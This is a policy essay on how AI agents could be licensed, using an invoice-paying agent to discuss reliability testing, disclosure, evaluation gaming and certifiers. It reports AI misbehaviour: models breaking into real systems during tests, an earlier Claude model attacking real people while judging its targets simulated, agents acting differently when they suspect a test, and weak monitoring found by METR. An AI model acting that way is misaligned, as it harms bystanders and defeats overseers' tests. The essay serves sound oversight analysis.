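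Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long a serious error can go unnoticed. The company scanned about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real system during a test. The scan missed some records of tests with internet access, which Anthropic found in August 2026 while preparing files for METR. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January, so a record that looked clean in July would have missed an incident six months old. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. This turned up the same four cases and no others as serious.

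### Reliability and average success

One agent can be much easier to license than another with the same error rate. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of bills correctly. If one fails on every credit note and nothing else, its licence can exclude credit notes, but no licence can exclude the other's mistakes if they fall on a random tenth of all bills.

Rabanser and colleagues measured this difference in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as browsing the web and working with files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent could issue refunds and change bookings. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answers in the marking key.

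Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were. They used the results to calculate 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

The consistency score is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The score is designed not to measure how capable the agent is, so a certifier would need the success rate as well.

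Over the 24 months, the models' success rates improved much more than their reliability. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Most handled broken tools well, but some were sensitive to a simple rewording of the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

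Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. But on GAIA they had become no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong. The invoice agent would need that ability to pass doubtful bills to a clerk. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which is a bad sign for an agent that pays bills.

These benchmarks are much too small to support a licence by themselves. The upper bound on an agent's error rate would still be about 11% if it passed all 26 airline tasks, and 1.8% if it passed all 165 GAIA tasks. The five attempts at each task measure consistency but add no new tasks. The study also used one harness for each benchmark and a language model to judge violations. Other harnesses, or models released since, might do better.

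Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into full use, with higher ones for agents that work alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant while a person checks its work, but its unpredictable failures could make it unacceptable without those checks.

### What developers publish

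A company choosing an agent today would struggle to find even basic test results. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex had documented third-party tests.

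Business agents, which would include the invoice agent, had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. HubSpot, which sells software for building such agents, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its product, but published neither the method nor the results. Nine of the 30 developers did report how well their agents performed on tests of ability.

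The survey covered only public information, and a developer may show more to a customer who signs a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. A licensing authority could require the test results. But some might not exist, because the business that configures an agent can't inspect the underlying model, and the developer can't foresee every way a customer will use it.

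### Old evidence after an update

The 3/*n* rule assumes that neither the agent nor the way people use it changes during the trials or afterwards. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini making this point about Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Strictly, then, a new version of the invoice agent starts again with no clean trials.

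That seems too strict if the developer has only corrected a spelling mistake in the agent's emails. The certifier could instead count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. If it counted 30,000 old trials at 10% and added 1,000 new ones, the total would be 4,000 and the bound about 0.075%. But the bound is only as reliable as the judgement behind the 10%. If the update replaced the underlying model, the right fraction might be close to zero.

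AI developers already rely on evidence about earlier models in a similar way. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic argued its risk assessment of two models would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its new ones have no severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies that conflict with what their developers intended. It also lists as a limitation that models could change suddenly as they grow. This matters because the safety of earlier versions is useful evidence about a new one only if the new one is a similar kind of system.

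If the company ran the new version on all 30,000 old bills, nobody would have to choose a discount. This would be a larger version of the nightly check, which uses 200 bills to detect unannounced model changes. But the developer may have used some of the old bills to correct the new version, which would then do better on them than on unfamiliar ones. Last year's bills also contain none of this year's frauds. The certifier should therefore keep some bills that the developer has never seen and add fresh ones each time. Rabanser and colleagues likewise recommend using tests that can generate new variations and repeating them over time, in case an agent's reliability declines as its surroundings change.

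### Evidence from agents in use

Some errors are too rare to find before release, so a licence would also have to rely on evidence from use. Developers already publish model cards, but these are based mainly on tests before release. Hadfield and colleagues propose "model deployment cards", in which AI companies would regularly report how their models behave in use. The idea came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies.

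A deployment card would have two parts. The first would cover outside use, including reliability, honesty towards users, attempts to misuse the model and how many succeeded. The second would cover the developer's own use, including task success rates, cheating on tasks, attempts to escape restrictions and signs of agents colluding. Companies might publish a card every quarter and show the more sensitive figures only to auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues think developers could start voluntarily, because they already have most of the data and one company's card would put pressure on the others to publish theirs.

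A model card would be too general to support a permit for the invoice agent. The certifier would need figures for each version of the agent, including how many payments it made, how many of those reviewers checked, how many errors they found and how many planted errors they caught. Three reported errors could be a good or bad result, depending on whether reviewers had checked 300,000 payments or 300.

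If the company paid 500 bills a day and a clerk checked a random 10%, the clerk would check 3,000 payments in 60 working days. Finding no errors would support an error rate below about 1 in 1,000, if the clerk noticed every error and the payments were varied enough. A hundred companies using the same version could check 300,000 payments, though many of their bills would come from the same large suppliers.

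The figures would still come from a company with an interest in good results. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify. She proposes that outside investigators gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the investigators. Invoice errors are much easier to define than the risk of losing control, so a certifier with access to the payment records could verify claims about them now.

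### What an outside reviewer could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside organisation can learn when a developer cooperates. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They describe the review, published in October, as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

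Jurkovic and colleagues at METR thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence would lead an outsider to believe.

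METR had reached a similarly divided verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but its own tests and the model's public record since release had persuaded it.

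More access helped but didn't remove the uncertainty. For its next assessment, METR received extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

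These reviews dealt with catastrophes that have never happened, which are far harder to assess than wrong payments. A certifier with the invoice agent's records could count errors, check a random sample and repeat the tests. But like METR, it could easily find itself believing that an agent is probably safe when the application fails to show it. It should then base the licensing decision on the application, because its belief may rest on something that the next version will change. If the invoice agent seems safe mainly because it can't do much damage, that reason may no longer hold once the developer installs a more capable model.

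## How could a licence be gamed?

An error-free run of 3,000 bills supports licensing the invoice agent only if the developer didn't prepare it for those particular bills and the company then uses the same agent for the same work. The developer and the company each have a reason to break these conditions, because the developer can't sell an agent that fails and the company has to keep paying a clerk to approve payments until the agent is licensed.

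### Tuning the agent to the examination

A developer that knows what an examination contains can train its agent on similar material. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this can help on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, get answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model.

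*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the results of training versions of a model on different amounts of data from LMArena. The version trained without this data won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a separate test that resembles the site's questions. The version whose training material was 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but the extra data did little for its performance on other tasks. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard doesn't represent the site because it has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. That is a fair defence of the site, but a licensing exam with fixed questions and automatic marking would be much more like ArenaHard.

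The best defence is to keep the test bills secret. This is difficult if the developer runs the agent on its own servers, because the developer can keep a copy of each bill the agent reads. Singh and colleagues point out that companies which connect their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every question the site sends them. The certifier would therefore have to use each bill only once and keep paying for new ones.

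Keeping the test secret also hides the certifier's mistakes, because outsiders can't find errors like those in the τ-bench airline tasks if they can't read the test. Publishing the bills after each examination, when they are no longer needed, would let outsiders check the marking.

### Submitting the best of many versions

An agent that makes a serious error on one bill in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-bill test that allows no errors. Suppose its developer enters 27 equally unreliable versions, each tested on a different set of bills. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. The developer could then present the version that passed by luck and not mention the others.

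Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased versions of Meta's models on Chatbot Arena in the month before the company released Llama 4 in 2025. The total was 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. The companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they decided not to release.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To test how much a second attempt could raise a score, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The simulations are less helpful, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

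LMArena replied that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. It also said its policy was not secret, because it had published its rules in March 2024 and let any company test several versions. It added that the two identical copies had scored within each other's margin of error.

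The last point doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks its highest-scoring version benefits from chance differences. LMArena's better argument was that visitors keep voting after a model's release. These new votes played no part in choosing the version, so they gradually reduce the effect of early luck on its score. Most examinations have no such correction because they end when the candidate passes.

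The operators promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. The site's current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), go further and treat the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until it has enough new votes. They also provide for a public list of retired models. Companies may still test several versions and receive the results in private, although Singh and colleagues had wanted the site to publish every score.

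A certifier could copy the rule about new votes by giving a second test, on new bills, to any version that passes the first. An agent that passed the first test by luck would again have only a 5% chance of passing the second. A developer could still repeat the pair of tests until it was lucky twice, so the certifier should also publish how many versions each developer entered. This record would be incomplete if the developer entered some versions under false identities or took them to a more lenient certifier.

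### Certifying one version and selling another

A developer might pass the examination with a slow, careful version of the invoice agent and then sell a cheaper one. Something like this may have happened on Chatbot Arena in April 2025, when Meta's Maverick model reached second place. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they preferred some lower-ranked models. Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the public one. Arena now requires companies that want an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical, and removes the model if they differ.

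A certifier can tie a certificate more tightly to one version of an agent by including a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the agent's files that changes if anyone edits them. But if the underlying model runs on an AI company's servers, the certifier has to trust the company to say which model it is running. A fingerprint also can't reveal whether the software was designed from the start to behave differently in a test.

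Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets emissions standards. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official test and turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected cars in the United States at about 590,000. The cars had the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so comparing the software's fingerprints would not have revealed the cheating.

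Two routine testing programmes also failed to detect Volkswagen's defeat devices. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that manufacturers had to test cars again after selling them, and that the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory.

The discovery came from tests by CAFEE, a centre at West Virginia University. According to CAFEE's timeline (2019), the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions. In the spring of 2013, the centre tested three cars in the laboratory and on the road. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions standard by 15 to 35 times on the road and the other by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a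 BMW diesel, met its emissions targets, which suggested that the standard was achievable.

The centre delivered its report in May 2014. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and announced a voluntary recall that December. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA then tested other new diesel models for similar software, and within two months it had accused Volkswagen of cheating with a second, larger type of engine.

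The researchers exposed Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads and measuring the exhaust without its help. A certifier could do something similar by planting false bills among the invoice agent's real ones, on dates that neither the developer nor the company knew in advance. The bank would know which payments to block. If the agent mishandled one bill in 20 in ordinary work, 60 planted bills would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake.

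Unannounced tests are much more useful for finding large differences than small ones. Volkswagen's emissions were so far above the standard that testing two of its cars was enough to raise the alarm. Confirming a very low error rate would take thousands of planted bills, and the company's suppliers and staff would soon tire of them.

### What the deployer can do

The company might get a permit for version 3.2, then lend that version's credential to a cheaper, untested agent. Tying the credential to one device or session would stop a thief from using it, but not a company that controls both agents. An auditor could compare the bank's records with the developer's. If the bank made 10,000 payments in a month but version 3.2 processed only 6,000 bills, another agent or a person must have sent the rest. This check needs independent records from the developer, which won't exist if the company runs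 the whole agent on its own computers.

The company could also split a large payment. The permit's daily total prevents this within a single day, but the agent could still pay a $50,000 bill over three days. A monthly limit for each supplier would prevent that. It would also avoid arguments about why a payment was split, since a builder may have good reasons to bill separately for each stage of a job. The limit works only if all the payments leave from one account, as the example permit requires. If the company used accounts at several banks, no bank would see the total.

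A deployer might describe how it uses an agent in a way that puts the agent in a less strictly regulated category. For example, it could report that a clerk approves every payment when the clerk actually approves the whole day's payments with one click. A regulator could guard against this by classifying agents by what they can do, so that any agent able to send a payment instruction would need a payment permit.

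That would be harder for an office assistant that a company uses to reject job applicants. No bank or other outside body has to approve a rejection, so the regulator would have to rely on complaints and inspections. Applicants who don't know that an agent rejected them are unlikely to complain.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently when it judges that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs in one test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which describes AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

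An agent that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's audit linked awareness of a test to a real choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. But the company said little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

The invoice agent might check bills more carefully in an examination, or less carefully because it concluded that the money wasn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier Claude model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour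 as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

A certifier should therefore take a failed examination seriously but be more cautious about a pass. Testing the agent on 30,000 bills instead of 3,000 would give a better estimate of how it behaves in examinations, but it might still behave differently at work. To detect such a difference, the certifier also needs results from planted bills and from checks on real payments.

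Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as a developer's employees, so that they could also examine models during development. Apollo is preparing to do this kind of work, so it has a stake in the proposal. The proposal makes sense for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it would be far too expensive for every business that sells an invoice agent.

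### Incident reports and penalties

Reports of mistakes in ordinary use would give the certifier evidence that no developer could prepare an agent for. But a company that might lose its licence for reporting a wrong payment has a reason to stop looking for mistakes. Banks and suppliers should therefore be able to report mistakes directly to the certifier, and the penalty for hiding a mistake should be heavier than the penalty for making one.

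Penalties also have to allow for the chance that nobody notices the violation. If the company could save $60,000 a year by lending its credential and had a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $600,000 to make lending unprofitable on average. A small company might not have that much money, in which case the fine would deter it only if it had posted a bond or the regulator could hold its managers responsible.

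Car manufacturers had been warned that cheating could be expensive. Yacobucci reports that the EPA had accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices as early as 1973, and that Honda paid $267 million and Ford $7.8 million to settle similar cases in 1998. *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2016) reports that Volkswagen later agreed to a $14.7 billion settlement over its smaller diesel engines. In 2017 the company agreed to a further $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Large penalties evidently do little to deter a company that expects to pass every test, so a regulator with a limited budget would probably gain more from better testing than from higher fines.

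### When to narrow the permit

Gaming is easiest to detect when someone other than the cheat has the evidence. A certifier can count how many versions a developer entered, and a bank can add up payments from an account. Anyone who can buy an agent can test whether it performs as well as the version that passed. For these forms of gaming, a regulator can reasonably grant a fairly broad permit and rely on checks to catch abuse.

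Evidence of cheating is much harder to get when a deployer lends a credential between its own agents or misdescribes work that no outsider sees. It may not exist when an agent behaves well only because it suspects a test. In these cases the permit should be narrow enough that successful cheating does little damage. The bank's list of 140 suppliers and its $5,000 limit would still apply if the company secretly switched agents, or if version 3.2 was less careful at work than in its examination. If no outside system can limit an agent's actions in this way, the agent should need a person's approval for anything irreversible, however well it did in the examination.

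## Who would issue, check and withdraw licences?

Before the invoice agent could get its permit, someone would have to choose an acceptable error rate, write secret test bills and count the versions the developer entered. Someone would also have to withdraw the permit if the agent started paying forged bills. A single body could do all of this, but few have both the skills and the legal powers.

### Four separate jobs

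Setting the standard means deciding, for example, that an agent may mishandle no more than one bill in 10,000. That figure affects how much money companies and their suppliers will lose, so a public authority should choose or at least approve it. Testing means finding out whether a particular version of the agent meets the standard. A tester needs technical skill and access to the agent, but not the power to punish anyone.

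Issuing licences requires power, because a licence matters only if operating without one is illegal or would get the company's payments blocked. Investigating companies and withdrawing licences require even more power, because an investigator must be able to demand records from an unwilling company and stop an agent within hours.

Giving several of these jobs to one body saves money but creates conflicts of interest. A certifier that writes its own standard can write one that its customers already meet. An authority that issued a licence may be slow to revoke it, because revoking it would mean admitting a mistake. American medicine divides the work between national organisations, which write the licensing examinations, and state boards, which issue licences and discipline doctors.

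The main candidates have different strengths:

| Candidate | Legal power | Expertise | Independence | Funding | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulator | Can forbid unlicensed use, impose fines and revoke permits | Knows its industry but may lack AI specialists | Doesn't need developers' business but faces political pressure | Taxes or fees | Slow to write rules, fast in an emergency |
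| Private certifier | None, unless a law gives its certificates force | Can hire AI specialists | Weak if developers choose and pay it | Fees from developers | Fast |
| Insurer | Can refuse cover | Good at pricing losses once it has enough claims | Loses money on bad agents but needs customers | Premiums | Fast |
| Payment network | Can refuse transactions under its contracts | Fraud and identity | Earns more when agents spend more | Transaction fees | Can block an agent almost at once |
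| Standards body | None | Broad, with much of it from industry | Favours companies that can spare staff for meetings | Members or taxes | Often takes years |
| Professional board | Can discipline the people it licenses | Knows the work better than the software | Its members often belong to the profession | Licence fees | Often takes months |

### The US government and AI models

The US government has come close to licensing AI, although its actions concern models rather than agents. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The order disclaimed any compulsory licensing. Just Security explains that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory scheme without authority from Congress, and the order cited none.

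Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them until July. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. It launched the model widely after the administration approved, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

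*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, also calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner, who works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote both pieces, so they are not independent. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June. The description seems fair, since OpenAI waited for an approval that no statute required, two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor.

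The episode shows how quickly a government can grant and withdraw permission. But the administration has not published its framework, and Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers. A company the government turned down would struggle to show that the decision was wrong without a public standard or test result to point to. This would be an even worse way to license agents because, while OpenAI can negotiate with the White House, a firm that wants its software to pay bills needs to read the rules in advance.

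The administration has also sought commitments on outside checks. On 3 December, its AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Because the accord is nonbinding, it does not compel companies to act on their auditors' findings.

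Congress could give the system a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None is law, and all three would leave stronger state laws in place.

The proposals differ most in who would test the models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model and would rely on independent organisations to test it. The revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards, even before the companies used them internally. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would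 take 18 months to start.

### What a regulator of agents would need

A regulator of models deals with a handful of companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. It adds that a testing requirement would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had enough staff to keep up with every release.

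That argument doesn't apply to agents, because thousands of companies may each connect the same model to different tools and accounts. If testing one agent took an examiner two weeks, 10,000 applications a year would require about 400 examiners, not counting recertification. The regulator could reduce the work by approving a standard version of an agent once and checking only how each deployer set it up. It would still need private testers or a much larger staff than a regulator of models would.

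The licensing body would also need a standard for each kind of work, power over deployers as well as developers, access to their logs, and a way to tell banks within minutes when it suspends a licence. None of the three federal proposals is mainly designed to provide these.

Existing regulators could do some of this work. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how Britain has mostly asked its regulators to govern the use of AI in their own sectors. A financial regulator, for example, already supervises payment firms and knows what a serious payment error costs. But the British government acknowledged in 2021 that regulators might contradict one another or duplicate work. An AI office assistant that pays bills and screens job applicants could need two licences with different rules about the same software update. A shared testing service could help, with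 each regulator deciding what the results justify in its own field.

In the United States, an agent permit might face fewer constitutional objections than a licence for a model. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any scheme to license a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Moving money out of an account looks much more like ordinary conduct than speech, but a permit for an agent that writes articles would be harder to defend.

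### Private certifiers under public supervision

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a way to add regulatory capacity without building a huge public agency. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check their results and could take away their licences.

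For invoice agents, the government might set a maximum rate of wrong payments. One private regulator might test the agents with planted bills, while another might monitor every payment by computer. The government would compare the error rates of the companies each regulator supervised. This works well if someone can measure the outcome soon enough to act on it. If the harm is rare or takes years to appear, a careless regulator could attract customers for a long time before its results looked worse.

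California has adopted a much weaker version. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", auditors the state recognises for their expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for recognising them and set procedures for suspending them for reasons such as false statements, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

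No company has to hire one of these organisations, because the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows developers and deployers to operate in California without an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

An earlier version offered companies more legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the state's Attorney General would have approved the certifiers, and a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Developers would have had a strong reason to get certified, but also to look for the certifier most likely to approve them. Amendments in August removed a proposed state commission and the state's duty to develop safety standards. BSA, a software trade association,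 welcomed those changes but still called the scheme premature.

The law covers AI systems as well as models, so one of these organisations could test the invoice agent. But California would need another law to make the resulting certificate a condition for removing the clerk.

Other states have gone further with frontier models. Illinois passed a law in July requiring annual independent audits of major developers, StateScoop reports. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. The Massachusetts Senate has voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. According to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, the provision is part of a larger bill that the Senate is still negotiating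 with the House, whose version omits it. It will lapse if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027.

A shortage of qualified auditors would matter less for invoice agents than for frontier models, because accountants already know how to sample payments and look for fraud. They would need help from people who know how to attack an AI agent. For other kinds of work, an approved certifier might still lack a good test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

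### An insurer's certificate

Companies can already buy a certificate for an AI agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. An approved auditor examines the company's policies and controls, and testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data, invents facts, obeys hidden instructions or misuses its tools. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every three months.

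The company that wants the certificate pays for it. Holders include UiPath, which sells office automation software, and ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. Quarterly testing suits software that changes often. But the standard covers many kinds of agent, so a certificate wouldn't show that the invoice agent met a particular error rate on bills.

AIUC also arranges insurance for certified agents, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need both. This could make its standards stricter, because an insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a good reason to test it properly. It could also make them looser, because an insurer has a reason to accept more customers, particularly if its policies cap payouts or exclude the most expensive kinds of loss. A regulator that relied on AIUC-1 should therefore ask who bears the losses when a certified agent fails, and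 compare insurance claims with the test results.

### Payment networks as gatekeepers

Card networks can act without a new law, because shops and banks that use them must follow their rules. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, a programme in which AI agents must be registered and verified before they can make payments for users. Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which agents that Visa has approved sign their requests to online shops so that the shops can check who sent them.

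This gives a network something close to the power to revoke a licence. If an agent started making fraudulent purchases, the network could stop recognising it, and every participating shop could then refuse it. A government would struggle to reach so many shops in so many countries as quickly.

As with other registers, the checks mainly cover identity and authorisation, not competence. Networks also earn fees when agents spend money, although they want to avoid fraud and disputes. If a dominant network unfairly rejects a developer, the developer might have no alternative, which is a reason for public rules on notice and appeals. The invoice agent might not use these networks at all, because companies often pay suppliers by bank transfer instead of by card. The company's own bank is the better gatekeeper for that agent's permit.

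### Standards bodies and professional boards

A bank can't check permits from dozens of certifiers if each describes an agent's limits in a different format. The US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on this problem. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on how existing standards for identifying and authorising software could apply to agents.

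NIST doesn't license anyone, and following its standards is usually voluntary, though a law or a bank's contract could make them binding. Identity is a good place for standards to start, because engineers can agree on how to check a signature without agreeing on how many wrong payments are acceptable.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gave deployers more practical advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations assess risks before deployment, limit an agent's tools and access, and make named people responsible. It also advises them to use technical controls throughout the agent's life, help users understand what the agent can do, and decide when a person must approve an action. The $5,000 limit and the clerk's check on new bank details would fit this advice well. But the framework is voluntary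 and gives the company no certificate to show a bank.

Professional boards could help decide what counts as competent work. An accountancy body could describe the checks a careful clerk makes before paying a bill to a changed account, and a certifier could turn them into test bills. The body could also discipline a member who approved an agent without reading its test report. Professional boards would be a poor choice to run the whole scheme, because few have software specialists and their members may want to protect their own work from competition.

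### Who should pay the tester?

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. Companies usually pay the accounting firms that audit them. California's law allows the same arrangement for AI audits if the fee is a reasonable market rate and doesn't depend on the result. An auditor may still lose next year's contract if its report is unfavourable.

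Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain factories to have their pollution audited each year, and each factory chose and paid its auditor. The researchers ran a two-year trial with the state's environmental regulator, randomly assigning 233 of 473 factories to a new system.

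Under the new system, the factories no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were inventing or adjusting them. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

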